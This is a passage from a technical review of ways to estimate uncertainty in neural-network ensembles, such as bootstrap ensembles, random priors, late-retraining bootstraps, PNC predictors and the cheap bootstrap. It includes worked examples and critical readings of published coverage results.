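Sluijterman and colleagues included the naive bootstrap in their simulations on eight datasets, where they knew the true function. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the predictions on noisy test targets and how far the coverage of the 80% confidence intervals typically deviates from 80%. The deviations come from the rounded scores in the original paper, so the plain ensemble's figures for Naval and Yacht differ slightly from the thesis figures given earlier.

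| Dataset | Error, plain ensemble | Error, bootstrap | Typical deviation, plain ensemble | Typical deviation, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.92 | 4.03 | 33 points | 42 points |
| Concrete | 10.4 | 12.5 | 29 points | 57 points |
| Energy | 2.73 | 3.38 | 26 points | 61 points |
| Kin8nm | 0.22 | 0.29 | 8 points | 79 points |
| Naval | 0.013 | 0.018 | 19 points | 77 points |
| Power | 5.01 | 5.66 | 35 points | 57 points |
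| Yacht | 3.26 | 3.86 | 37 points | 47 points |
| Wine | 0.65 | 0.68 | 16 points | 29 points |

An 80% interval that never contained f(x) would have coverage 80 points below its nominal level. The bootstrap's intervals come close to that on Kin8nm and Naval, so they must miss f(x) almost every time at almost every input.

One possible reason is that the intervals are too narrow by construction. Sluijterman and colleagues give the formula for the plain ensemble's interval but cite earlier work for the naive bootstrap's. The widths they report can be used to check this on the four datasets for which they also estimated V and T. If the bootstrap interval uses the same formula as the plain one, it should be wider by a factor of √((V + T)/T). If it instead divides the variance by the number of members, which is five, it should be 2.24 times narrower than that.

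| Dataset | Expected width, undivided spread | Expected width, divided spread | Reported width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.8 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Concrete | 9.1 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| Energy | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Kin8nm | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The reported widths clearly fit the undivided spread on Boston, Concrete and Energy, and lie between the divided and undivided spreads on Kin8nm. So the intervals were probably about wide enough for the variance, and the problem was where they were centred.

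The errors on Kin8nm support this. The bootstrap's mean squared error was 0.084, against 0.048 for the plain ensemble. Noise adds the same amount to both figures, so the 0.036 increase is all error in predicting f(x). Its square root is 0.19, while the interval extends only 0.06 on either side of the prediction. The error must be mostly bias, because it recurs in nearly every simulated dataset and the variance of a single network on Kin8nm, from data and seeds together, was only 0.0027, less than a tenth of the increase.

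Sluijterman and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the smaller amount of effective data. Having less data explains why the errors grew, but hardly explains by how much. Kin8nm has more than 8,000 observations, and losing 37% of the distinct training examples should raise a variance of 0.0027 by less than 0.002. The bias would have to grow very steeply to account for the rest of the increase. A difference in how the bootstrap networks were trained or implemented seems at least as likely, so these scores are weaker evidence about resampling in general than they appear to be.

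### What happened after adjusting for the missing examples

*Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* (Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran, 2020) found that bootstrap ensembles of deep networks had no benefit over simpler baselines, even after adjusting for the percentage of unique examples. This suggests that missing examples are not the bootstrap's only problem. Nixon and colleagues concluded that the result casts doubt on data randomisation as a source of uncertainty in deep learning.

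Later papers summarise the result differently. Sluijterman and colleagues cite the study as attributing the result to the loss of unique data, which is the hypothesis the adjustment was meant to test. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) concludes from it that an ensemble trained on random subsets does not seem to beat one model trained on all the data. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that the study used small ensembles and problems with little label noise, and that it scored marginal predictions (predictions for one input at a time).

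The missing data variance barely affects such scores. In the running example, the noise variance for the concrete recipe is 16 and the average of five members has a variance of 4.5. The correct predictive variance is therefore 20.5, while a plain ensemble reports about 16 + 2 = 18. Correcting this improves the expected negative log-likelihood by only 0.004, from 2.015 to 2.010, and a 0.9% rise in the mean squared error would cancel that gain. A bootstrap could therefore estimate the data variance perfectly and still score worse than a plain ensemble because its members had trained on less data.

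On problems with little label noise, the data variance may really be small, as it was when Jain and Bates measured it on CIFAR-10. A null result on such problems would not carry over to noisy regression.

A deeper limitation of marginal scores is that they cannot separate noise from epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier example of errors that cancel, a method estimated the noise variance as 22 instead of 16 and the epistemic variance as 3 instead of 9. Its prediction for the next cylinder was still correct because both pairs sum to 25. However, it would underestimate the variance of the average of the next ten cylinders of that recipe. The correct variance is 9 + 16/10 = 10.6, because an error in the estimated mean affects all ten cylinders alike, but the method would give 3 + 22/10 = 5.2.

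Scoring a joint prediction, which covers several outcomes at once, can therefore detect an error that scoring each outcome alone misses.

### Random prior functions

Dwaracherla and colleagues scored joint predictions as well as marginal ones and compared three kinds of ensemble:

| Ensemble | Random initial weights | Random prior functions | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (ensemble-N) | Yes | No | No |
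| With priors (ensemble-P) | Yes | Yes | No |
| With priors and bootstrapping (ensemble-BP) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A random prior function is a second network, with random weights that never change, whose output is added to that of the trainable network. Member m predicts:

fₘ(x) = gₘ(x) + pₘ(x)

Training adjusts only gₘ, so gₘ learns whatever must be added to pₘ to fit the data. For example, if cylinders of a measured recipe average 42 and two members' prior functions give 5 and −3 there, their trainable parts learn to output about 37 and 45, so both members predict about 42. For a recipe unlike any in the data, training doesn't make the trainable parts cancel the priors, so the two members' predictions differ.

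The disagreement represents whatever initial uncertainty the data have not yet resolved. It does not reflect label noise. If the cylinders of the measured recipe happen to be strong and average 42 instead of 40, every member fits 42, whatever its prior function. In the wide-network formula, the random initial output plays the same role as a prior function, and the spread it produces does not depend on the labels.

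Scaling up the priors does not solve the problem. In the earlier case of one recipe measured 25 times, the training variance was 0.0083 and the data variance was 0.033. Multiplying the variance of the initial outputs by five would raise the variance at that recipe to about 0.041, the sum of the two. But it would also raise the variance at an unrelated recipe from 1 to 5, although nothing about that recipe had changed.

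### Why uneven noise favours the bootstrap

Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a general version of this mismatch for Bayesian linear regression. As described earlier, a plain ensemble there has no spread at all, and an ensemble with random anchors and the right noise on its targets matches the correct distribution exactly. Their theorem concerns ensembles that have anchors, the linear equivalent of prior functions, but no target noise. It gives a lower bound on how far such an ensemble must be from the correct distribution, provided that its mean is right:

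distance ≥ ½ Σᵢ ln[(1 + nγ̄) / (1 + nγᵢ)]

Here n is the number of examples, γᵢ is the signal-to-noise ratio in direction i of the input space, and γ̄ is the average of these ratios. The distance is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The bound is zero when all the ratios are equal and grows as they become more unequal.

Suppose strength depends linearly on the amounts of cement and of an additive, and both coefficients have a prior variance of 1. The engineer has tested 100 cylinders, in which the cement content varied a lot between recipes (γ = 1) and the additive hardly varied (γ = 0.01). The correct variances are 1/101 = 0.0099 for the cement coefficient and 1/2 = 0.5 for the additive. Anchors alone produce variances proportional to the squares of the correct ones, multiplied by a single factor that the modeller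 can choose. The factor that minimises the distance from the correct distribution is 51.5, which gives variances of 0.005 for cement and 12.9 for the additive. These are about half the correct variance for cement and 26 times the correct variance for the additive, and the remaining distance is about 1.29.

In the linear theory, adding noise to the targets corrects the underestimate while keeping every training example. The theory therefore supports adding randomness to the data, but not dropping about 37% of the examples, as resampling does.

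#### Experiments with networks

In their classification experiments, Dwaracherla and colleagues bootstrapped by giving each training example a random weight for each ensemble member. An example was kept with probability p and otherwise had a weight of zero. With p = 0.5, a member trains on about half the data, which is fewer distinct examples than in an ordinary resample.

The first experiments used synthetic two-class problems with labels generated by random networks. None of the 100-member ensembles was statistically distinguishable from a single network on marginal predictions, but the priors greatly improved joint predictions. Bootstrapping added nothing when the settings were tuned separately for each problem, but it did help when one setting was used for all of them.

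They then made the noise uneven by flipping a quarter of the labels in one class. Bootstrapping now improved the joint predictions even with tuned priors, but again made no significant difference to the marginal ones. If Nixon and colleagues scored only marginal predictions, they could have missed a similar gain.

The results on CIFAR-10 photographs were similar. With the original labels, ten-member ensembles gained nothing from bootstrapping, and keeping only half the examples made even the marginal predictions worse. But when Dwaracherla and colleagues mislabeled a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes, keeping 90% or 75% of the examples clearly improved joint predictions, and keeping 90% also improved marginal predictions. The priors alone barely helped.

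In a simulated task, an agent repeatedly chose among four actions with uncertain rewards and different amounts of noise. The plain ensemble led to far worse choices than the one with priors, and adding bootstrapping improved the choices further.

None of these tests measures the coverage of f(x), and flipping labels in half the classes is an artificial way to make the noise uneven, though uneven noise is common in regression. The data variance is large where the noise is large. Resampling responds to this directly, unlike random seeds or prior functions, because it changes which noisy labels each member fits.

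### How much data variance a resampled ensemble recovers

Jiménez and colleagues tested whether the spread of a bootstrap ensemble is as large as the combined variance from data and seeds. They trained each member on a sample of 60% of the training data and compared the ensemble's spread with their reference distribution, which varies both the data and the seeds.

| Task | Reference variance | Plain ensemble's spread | Bootstrap ensemble's spread |
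|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 100 examples | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Synthetic, 500 examples | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Taxi trips, 12,067 examples | 0.0129 | 0.0083 | 0.0082 |

Resampling recovered none of the missing variance. On the synthetic task, the two ensembles differed by much less than the variation between runs, and both were far below the reference.

This is surprising, because smaller samples should make the members differ more. In the example of estimating a mean, averages of 60 draws from 100 measurements vary about 1.7 times as much as averages of 100 draws. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the fact that the bootstrap can only reuse examples from the original dataset. On the synthetic task, about seven of the 100 inputs fall in the region where the true function oscillates rapidly. A resample can only drop or repeat those inputs, whereas a new dataset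 would put inputs at other points of the oscillation, and a network trained on it could learn a quite different curve.

The training probably contributed as well. If the 60% sample was drawn with replacement, each member had only about 45 distinct examples out of 100. The bootstrap members also made the same number of passes as the plain ones, so they took fewer update steps because each pass had fewer examples. Shorter training tends to keep networks more similar, which would offset the extra variation from resampling.

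Bootstrapping did not make the predictions worse. With 100 examples, the average bias was 0.125 for the bootstrap ensemble and 0.147 for the plain one, and with 500 examples it was 0.085 against 0.100. The naive bootstrap made far larger errors in the simulations of Sluijterman and colleagues, so this result is another reason to doubt that missing examples alone caused those errors. But the bootstrap's spread was still only about a seventh of the reference variance at 100 examples and a quarter at 500, so an engineer who used it would be about as overconfident as with a plain ensemble.

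## Adding the data variance to an existing ensemble

Resampling the training set changes the ensemble's members and therefore its average prediction, often for the worse. Several methods avoid this by keeping the trained networks unchanged, estimating the data variance V separately, and adding it when they compute the interval. For an ensemble of M members, the total should be V + T/M, the variance of the members' average. The disagreement between members already provides an estimate of T, so only V is still needed.

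### Repeating the last 30% of training

The classical way to estimate V is the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new targets from a fitted model, fits a second model to them, and measures how far the predictions move. With a neural network, the second fit would normally start from a new seed, so the movement would also include training variance. Averaging out the seeds would take an ensemble for each simulated dataset, or 250 networks for 50 datasets with five networks per ensemble.

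Sluijterman and colleagues avoid this cost in their method, Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles, by restarting each network late in its training. Each member goes through four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, but save a copy of its weights and of the optimiser's internal state after 70% of the passes through the data.
2. Simulate a new target for every training input, drawn from a normal distribution with the finished network's own mean and variance at that input.
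3. Load the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of training on the simulated targets.
4. Record how far the prediction at the input of interest has moved.

If a member predicts a mean of 39 and a noise variance of 14 for a recipe, it therefore retrains on simulated cylinders whose strengths scatter around 39 with a standard deviation of 3.7. The ensemble still predicts the average of the original members, so its accuracy does not change.

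The interval combines two estimates:

V̂ = (1/M) Σ (retrainedₘ − originalₘ)²

T̂ = (1/(M − 1)) Σ (originalₘ − average)²

interval = average ± t × √(V̂ + T̂/M)

The multiplier t again comes from Student's t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose that the five members from the first section move as follows when they retrain:

| Member | Original prediction | After retraining | Change | Squared change |
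|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 42 | +3 | 9 |
| 2 | 42 | 41 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | 37 | −3 | 9 |
| 4 | 43 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 41 | 42 | +1 | 1 |
| Average | 41 | 41 | 0 | 4 |

V̂ is 4, and the original predictions give T̂ = 10/4 = 2.5. The variance of the average is 4 + 2.5/5 = 4.5, so the 95% interval is 41 ± 2.78 × 2.12, or about 35.1 to 46.9. The plain ensemble's interval was 37.1 to 44.9.

The corrected interval can be narrower than the original, because the method divides the training variance by M as well as adding V. With the average variances from the taxi data (V = 0.0033, T = 0.0096), a five-member ensemble's interval would become about 18% narrower.

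For a prediction interval, Sluijterman and colleagues simulate many observations and use their quantiles as the endpoints. Each simulated observation includes an error drawn from the t distribution and scaled by √(V̂ + T̂/M), plus normal noise whose variance is the average of the members' noise variances.

The extra training adds 30% to the computation for each member, so training five members takes as much computation as training 6.5 ordinary networks. Prediction takes twice as many forward passes, since each input must go through both the original and the retrained version of every member. The method works only for regression because it needs separate outputs for the mean and the noise.

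### What the coverage theorem assumes

Sluijterman and colleagues prove that the 95% interval contains f(x) at least 95% of the time under two assumptions. The first is the error model described earlier, in which the data error and the training errors are independent and normal with mean zero. The second is that retraining shifts a member's prediction by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and the same variance as the data error.

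The share of the variance that comes from training is unknown, so the proof must cover every possible value. If all the variance came from training, the ratio of the prediction error to its estimated standard error would follow a t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, and coverage would be exactly 95%. If it all came from the data, the ratio would follow a t distribution with M degrees of freedom, and coverage with five members would be 96.1%. Between these extremes, the probability of a miss is a convex function of the training share, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two end values, which is 5%. In the running example, with V = 4 and T = 2.5, coverage is about 97%, compared with 86% for the plain interval.

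Large-sample theory supports both assumptions for a parametric model whose fit involves no randomness. In that case, the fitted parameters vary around the true ones in nearly the same way as the refitted parameters vary around the fitted ones. Sluijterman and colleagues say this does not prove the assumptions for neural networks. They checked the assumptions on the Boston simulation by tracking one member's errors, and its changes after retraining, over 100 simulated datasets. Both looked normally distributed at most inputs, but the bias described earlier violates the mean-zero assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds.

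### Whether a late restart isolates the data variance

The theorem assumes that retraining measures only V. The argument for this assumption is that the loss, as a function of the weights, has many valleys, and the seed determines which one a training run reaches. New targets should shift each valley's lowest point slightly without removing the valley. A network that starts from random weights could end in any valley, but after 70% of training it has probably entered one, and the new targets only move it to that valley's new lowest point.

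Du, Barut and Jin (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks*, resample the training data and start each refit from the weights of the previous one. This "warm start" cuts the number of training iterations by about a factor of ten. They argue that it would be invalid for an ordinary network, which would settle in the nearest minimum and so still be influenced by examples left out of the current resample. They therefore classify images with convexified networks, whose loss has a single minimum that training reaches from any starting point.

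Sluijterman and colleagues restart the network so that it stays near the old solution, which cancels the effect of the seed. But a network that restarts late may keep part of what it learned from the original targets and then change too little in response to the new ones.

The earlier example of estimating a mean from 25 measurements shows the size of this effect. Each member starts at the average of the original measurements. The average of 25 simulated measurements varies around that value with a variance of 0.04, which is the correct V. If each training step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the simulated average, ten steps take the member 65% of the way, and the estimated variance is 0.65² × 0.04 = 0.017. Thirty steps take it 96% of the way and give 0.037. In a real network, shrinking the step size towards the end of training would have the same effect as stopping early.

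#### How much to retrain

Sluijterman and colleagues tried four retraining fractions. The figures for 30% match their Boston results, so the dataset is evidently Boston. The last column is a rough estimate of the V̂ that would give each average width, calculated from the interval formula with the measured T of 1.52.

| Part of training repeated | Score of 80% confidence interval | Average width | Implied V̂ |
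|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain ensemble) | 0.11 | 3.0 | – |
| 10% | 0.115 | 2.84 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.091 | 3.16 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.078 | 3.4 | 0.93 |
| 40% | 0.061 | 3.7 | 1.15 |

Retraining for only 10% makes the interval narrower than the plain ensemble's and the score slightly worse. The score improves as the fraction rises to 40%. Sluijterman and colleagues conclude that any fraction between 20% and 40% works well without tuning.

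On Boston, the data variance measured by training networks on fresh targets was 0.92. Repeating 30% of training gives roughly this variance, and repeating 40% gives about a quarter more, yet 40% scores better. This is probably because predictions on Boston are often biased, and a wider interval still covers the true value for some of the biased ones. Choosing the fraction with the best score would therefore overestimate V, and the excess would compensate for some of the bias by accident. A user with real data cannot compute the score.

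#### Checking the two variances against the truth

The two estimated variances add up to nearly the measured total on three datasets but overshoot it by 22% on Kin8nm. This sum is a lenient test, because the same estimate of T is added to get the sum and subtracted from the measured total to get the reference value of V. Comparing only the estimates of V gives larger errors. The retraining estimate is 1% too low on Boston, 9% too low on Concrete, 7% too high on Energy and 60% too high on Kin8nm. For a five-member ensemble on Kin8nm, the 60% overestimate would make the interval about 20% too wide, which fits the corrected method's slightly worse score there.

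One possible reason is that the method repeats a fixed fraction of training, so larger datasets get more updates. Kin8nm has 16 times as many observations as Boston. With 32 examples per update, repeating 24 passes takes up to about 6,000 updates on Kin8nm and fewer than 400 on Boston. The extra updates give the network more time to drift for reasons unrelated to the targets. Repeating the last 30% of training on the original targets, with the examples in a new order, would measure this drift.

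#### Dependence on the estimated noise

The noise in the simulated targets is set by the network's estimate of the noise variance in the real ones. Halving the estimated noise variance roughly halves V̂, as the wide-network formula implies. In the running example, V̂ would fall from 4 to 2 and coverage from about 97% to about 92%.

The method helps a great deal when networks overfit moderately. Sluijterman and colleagues trained large networks on seven points of pure noise without a weight penalty. The members of the plain ensemble all passed close to the same seven targets, so their intervals nearly vanished there. The retrained networks fit different targets at those points, and the corrected intervals sometimes even widened there. But if the networks overfit so badly that their estimated noise is close to zero, the simulated targets nearly equal the fitted values, retraining changes little,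 and both methods give almost no uncertainty.

### A Bayesian term that needs no retraining

One can also compute the missing variance directly from the trained networks. In *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, Hoffmann and Elster (2021) start from the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the data. If the weights have a normal prior with variance 1/λ, training with a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights searches for a peak of the posterior. A deep ensemble finds several such peaks. Replacing the posterior with equal spikes of zero width at the members' weights gives exactly the usual ensemble formulas.

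Real peaks have some width, because other weights near the peak fit the data almost as well. Hoffmann and Elster therefore replace each spike with a narrow normal distribution of variance γ. To keep the algebra simple, they let only the last layer's weights vary. Let h(x) be the p outputs of the last hidden layer, so that the predicted mean is a weighted sum of them. Random changes of variance γ in those weights then give the prediction a variance of γ|h(x)|², where |h(x)|² is the sum of the squares of the p outputs.

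They choose γ by maximising the evidence lower bound, a standard measure of how well an approximation fits the posterior. It rewards fitting the data and penalises distance from the prior. For one member, the terms that contain γ are:

−½ γ × [Σ |h(xᵢ)|² / σ²(xᵢ) + pλ] + ½ p log γ

The sum runs over the N training examples. The first part is the cost of moving the weights away from the best fit, and the second favours a wide distribution over a spike. Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives:

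γ = p / (Σ |h(xᵢ)|² / σ²(xᵢ) + pλ)

The epistemic variance at x becomes the ordinary spread plus the average of γₘ|hₘ(x)|² over the members. The derivation assumes that the peaks are far apart relative to their widths. Adding this term requires no retraining, only one pass over the training data to compute the sum.

#### How large the term is

If the noise is constant and the prior is weak, the new term's average over the training inputs is σ²p/N, which is also the data variance of a linear model with p parameters. The two agree because the Bayesian posterior and the bootstrap describe nearly the same variation for simple models, as in the logistic regression of Jain and Bates. Hoffmann and Elster's term can therefore be used to estimate the last layer's contribution to V.

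Their results on four real datasets follow this formula closely. Their networks have 32 units in the last hidden layer, so the term should raise the ratio of epistemic to noise variance by about 32/N. The figures are for five members:

| Dataset | Training examples N | Ratio, plain ensemble | Ratio, extended ensemble | Increase | 32/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquatic toxicity | 437 | 0.030 | 0.088 | 0.058 | 0.073 |
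| Yacht resistance | 246 | 0.284 | 0.412 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| Blog feedback | 52,397 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| Song release year | 463,715 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.00007 |

Hoffmann and Elster infer from the missing increase on the song data that a plain ensemble is good enough there. The table does not support this, because a term of size σ²p/N becomes negligible on any large dataset, whatever the actual data variance. On the Protein benchmark, the measured data variance fell more slowly than 1/N.

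The σ²p/N term can also be too small at moderate training set sizes. In the Concrete simulation of Sluijterman and colleagues, the noise variance was about 64 and the last hidden layer had 20 units. With about 1,000 examples, the term is between 1 and 2, while the measured data variance was 6.6. The formula leaves out how the earlier layers respond to the targets.

Using a single γ for all last-layer weights causes another error. In the earlier example of 100 cylinders with two ingredients, the correct variances were 0.0099 for the cement coefficient and 0.5 for the additive coefficient, because the amount of additive hardly varied in the data. The formula gives 2/(101 + 2) = 0.019 for both, which is about twice the correct value for cement and about 1/26 of the correct value for the additive. The interval would therefore be far too narrow for a recipe with an unusual amount of additive.

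#### Coverage in simulations

Hoffmann and Elster used simulated data to test how often 95% intervals contain the true function. In the first test, ten networks learned a curve from 200 observations with a noise standard deviation of 10. The plain ensemble's intervals contained the true curve at fewer than 60% of the test inputs, and the extended ensemble's intervals contained it at all of them. Part of the excess over 95% arises because the extended variance, T + V, includes the full spread T, while the average of ten members has a variance of only V + T/10.

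The second test used a function of two inputs with a noise standard deviation of 0.2, and varied the number of examples and ensemble members. The extended ensemble covered more than 80% of test inputs in almost every setting and consistently did better than the plain one. A single network with the added term covered about 70%, while the original method gives no epistemic uncertainty for a single network. Adding members did not improve coverage further, and the gap between the two methods shrank as the number of examples grew.

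Most of these figures are below the nominal 95%. They are also the share of test inputs that one fitted ensemble covers, which is a weaker check than coverage over repeated datasets. They are good evidence that the plain intervals were too narrow in these examples, but weaker evidence that the extended intervals have the right width.

### Approximating the refits

Gibson, Tipton and colleagues (2026), in *Ribbon*, keep the idea of refitting to altered data but replace each refit with a calculation around one trained network. They give the n training examples random weights wᵢ that sum to 1, a smooth form of the bootstrap. The fitted parameters then shift by approximately:

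shift ≈ −H⁻¹ Σ (wᵢ − 1/n) gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss, which determines how that example pulls the parameters, and H measures how sharply the average loss curves around the fit. The same pull moves the parameters further in directions where the curvature is weak. With the standard bootstrap weights, the shifts have covariance H⁻¹GH⁻¹/(n + 1), where G is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ. Statisticians call this the sandwich formula.

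G reflects the model's actual errors, so the estimate does not depend on the model's own noise estimate. In the earlier example of the mean of 25 measurements, the model assumes a noise variance of 1. If the true noise variance is 4, the correct variance of the mean is 0.16. The curvature alone, which the common Laplace approximation uses, gives 1/25 = 0.04, while the sandwich formula gives about 3.84/26 = 0.148. The two methods agree for large n if the assumed noise is right.

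If a network trained with a squared-error loss fits its training labels exactly, every gradient is zero, and so is the estimated variance. The formal results of Gibson and colleagues apply to regular models with a fixed number of parameters, and they present their neural-network experiments only as empirical support. They also let the user rescale the overall variance on validation data, but noise usually dominates such data, so it provides little information about the width of a confidence interval.

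### Refitting a generative model

*Deep Bootstrap* (Chang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses full refits. It also replaces the Gaussian noise of a deep ensemble with a distribution learned by a conditional diffusion model, a network that turns random noise step by step into a plausible target for a given input. To predict f(x), the method generates as many targets at x as there are training examples and averages them.

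To build the interval, they generate a new target for every training input, train a new diffusion model on the new data and predict f(x) again. They repeat this 200 times. They use the spread of the new predictions around the original one to estimate the spread of the original around the truth, and its quantiles give the ends of the interval.

Each refit includes new training randomness, so the differences contain T as well as V. This is appropriate here because the prediction comes from a single model, whose error contains both. But it means the method replaces an existing ensemble rather than correcting one.

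The experiments used known functions of five or ten inputs with standard normal noise and a nominal coverage of 95%:

| Test function | Training examples | Coverage | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bounded inputs | 122,500 | 94.8% | 0.117 |
| 5 unbounded inputs | 122,500 | 94.5% | 0.290 |
| 10 unbounded inputs, linear | 97,500 | 94.6% | 0.119 |
| 10 bounded inputs | 197,500 | 93.8% | 0.158 |
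| 10 unbounded inputs, oscillating | 197,500 | 94.2% | 0.278 |

These are the best coverage figures among the methods discussed so far, but they come from an easier test. Chang and colleagues had around 100,000 examples or more in every case, while the plain ensemble's worst failures occurred on datasets with hundreds. Coverage is again the share of 2,500 test inputs that one fitted model's intervals cover. Chang and colleagues didn't compare the method with any alternative, so the table doesn't show whether one that needs much less computation would have done as well.

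Chang and colleagues prove that the distribution of the refitted differences and the distribution of the true error get closer as the data grow. As they point out, this does not guarantee coverage. Both distributions shrink towards zero, so they would get closer even if the refitted differences were always spread half as widely as the true error, and a 95% interval would then cover the truth about 67% of the time. To guarantee coverage, they also assume a mild condition on the quantiles and that the two distributions still match after the errors are rescaled to a constant size. This second assumption is most of what a user would want the theorem to prove.

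## Confidence intervals from a few retrained networks

Estimating the data variance V by bootstrapping a whole ensemble requires training every member on every resample. Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles avoid this by repeating only the end of each member's training. Huang and colleagues instead remove the training variance T with one extra network, then estimate V from as few as two fits.

### Subtracting a second network

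The procedural-noise-correcting (PNC) predictor consists of two networks that start from identical random weights. The main network trains on the real labels. The auxiliary network trains on the same inputs with artificial labels, each equal to the average output of untrained networks at that input. Under the usual initialisation this average is zero, so these labels can all be zero. The PNC prediction is then the main network's output minus the auxiliary network's.

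The wide-network formula shows why this works. With s for the output of the untrained network, X for the training inputs, w(x) for the weights on the labels and y for the labels themselves:

main = w(x) · y + [s(x) − w(x) · s(X)]

auxiliary = w(x) · 0 + [s(x) − w(x) · s(X)]

main − auxiliary = w(x) · y

The bracket contains all the randomness from the initial weights. It does not depend on the labels, so it is the same in both networks and cancels. The remainder is the prediction of an ensemble with infinitely many members.

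In the earlier example of one recipe measured many times, with k = 1 and L = 0.1, a trained network predicts 0.091 times its initial output plus 0.909 times the mean label. If the mean label is 0.3, two different seeds might give:

| Seed | Initial output | Main network | Auxiliary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.2 | 0.382 | 0.109 | 0.273 |
| b | −0.8 | 0.200 | −0.073 | 0.273 |

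A network trained only on zeros does not output zero everywhere. The penalty keeps its weights near their starting values, and no label constrains its output between the training inputs, so part of the initial function remains. Starting the main network from a constant zero function as a shortcut would violate the formula's assumption of random initial weights.

Subtracting the second network lowers the variance of a single network's prediction from V + T to V, while a five-member ensemble lowers it only to V + T/5. The gain depends on the two networks having the same seed error. If their errors have equal variance T and correlation ρ, the difference has a training variance of 2T(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9 this equals the T/5 of a five-member ensemble, and below ρ = 0.5 the subtraction makes the prediction noisier than one network alone. A network of ordinary width adapts its features to its labels,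 so networks trained on concrete strengths and on zeros could have quite different errors.

### An interval from batches

Once the training variance is gone, the interval only has to reflect V. Batching, a technique from the analysis of computer simulations, splits the training set into b equal parts and computes a PNC prediction from each part. With pⱼ for the prediction from batch j and p̄ for their average:

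S² = (1/(b − 1)) Σ (pⱼ − p̄)²

interval = p̄ ± t × S/√b

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with b − 1 degrees of freedom. If the engineer gets 38, 43, 41 and 42 from four batches of cylinders, the average is 41, S is 2.16 and t is 3.18, so the 95% interval is 41 ± 3.4.

This is the textbook interval for the mean of b measurements. The batches are separate datasets with their own inputs and targets, so there is no need to simulate new ones. But each network trains on only a fraction of the data. Averaging across batches offsets the resulting extra variance, but not any extra bias.

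### The cheap bootstrap

Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, proposed an alternative that keeps the fit to the full dataset. The user computes the original prediction p, draws R ordinary resamples, and refits the model to each one to get p₁ to p_R:

S² = (1/R) Σ (pⱼ − p)²

interval = p ± t × S

This t has R degrees of freedom. S is not divided by √R, because each shift pⱼ − p simulates the error of the full-data prediction. If the original prediction is 41 and four resamples give 39, 42, 44 and 40, S is 1.94 and t is 2.78, so the interval is 41 ± 5.4. Huang and colleagues apply this method to PNC predictions, which requires two networks for the original data and two for each resample.

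An ordinary bootstrap needs dozens of resamples to estimate the standard error accurately. The cheap bootstrap uses a rough estimate and a larger multiplier. In large samples, the error of the original prediction and the shift after resampling are independent normal variables with the same unknown standard deviation. Their ratio does not depend on that standard deviation, and with a single resample it follows a t distribution with one degree of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7. If the resample moves the prediction from 41 to 43, the interval is 41 ± 25. Another dataset might produce a tiny shift and an interval too short to contain the value being estimated, but the multiplier is large enough that 95% of intervals across datasets do contain it.

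The price is width. Lam calculated how much wider the interval is, on average, than one based on a known standard error. The same figures hold for batching, since it uses the same family of multipliers:

| Networks trained | Batches | Resamples | Multiplier t | Average extra width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 12.71 | 417% |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 4.30 | 95% |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 3.18 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 2.78 | 33% |
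| 22 | 11 | 10 | 2.23 | 11% |

Four networks are enough for a valid interval, but hardly enough for a useful one. Methods that train the same number of networks can also differ in computation. Eight networks that each train on a quarter of the data need about as much computation per pass as two networks trained on all of it, whereas each network trained on a resample processes as many examples as the original dataset contains.

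Lam tested the principle on a simple problem, estimating the 60th percentile of an exponential distribution from 100 observations. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the 95% cheap bootstrap interval covered the true value 92% of the time with one resample and 93% with two. The standard-error bootstrap cannot produce an interval from one resample. Its intervals covered the true value 67% of the time with two resamples and 86% with five.

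### Coverage at one test point

Huang and colleagues tested both intervals on simulated data. The true function was the sum of the sines of 2, 4, 8 or 16 inputs, each between 0 and 0.2, and the training sets had 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 examples. For each of the 16 combinations of input count and training set size, they drew 100 new datasets and checked whether the interval at one point, with every input equal to 0.1, contained the true value. They used four batches (eight networks) or four resamples (ten networks). They compared the results with Monte Carlo dropout, adjusting the dropout rate so that its intervals were about as wide as the others or wider.

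In an appendix they repeated the test with a second function, the sum of x sin x over the inputs. They also adapted three real datasets by treating the recorded labels as true values, adding fresh noise to the training labels 40 times, and checking the interval against a held-out label. The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals:

| Data | Batching | Cheap bootstrap | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
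| Sum of sines, 16 combinations | 95–99% | 97–100% | 86–99% |
| Sum of x sin x, 16 combinations | 94–100% | 94–100% | 85–99% |
| Boston, Concrete and Energy, 5 tests each | 97.5–100% | 92.5–100% | 67.5–90% |

Each figure is imprecise because it comes from 100 repetitions or fewer. Pooled over the 16 combinations for the sum of sines, coverage is 97% for batching and 99% for the cheap bootstrap, with a standard error of about half a percentage point, so both kinds of interval are somewhat too wide. Huang and colleagues count any coverage of at least 95% as a success, which doesn't penalize excess width.

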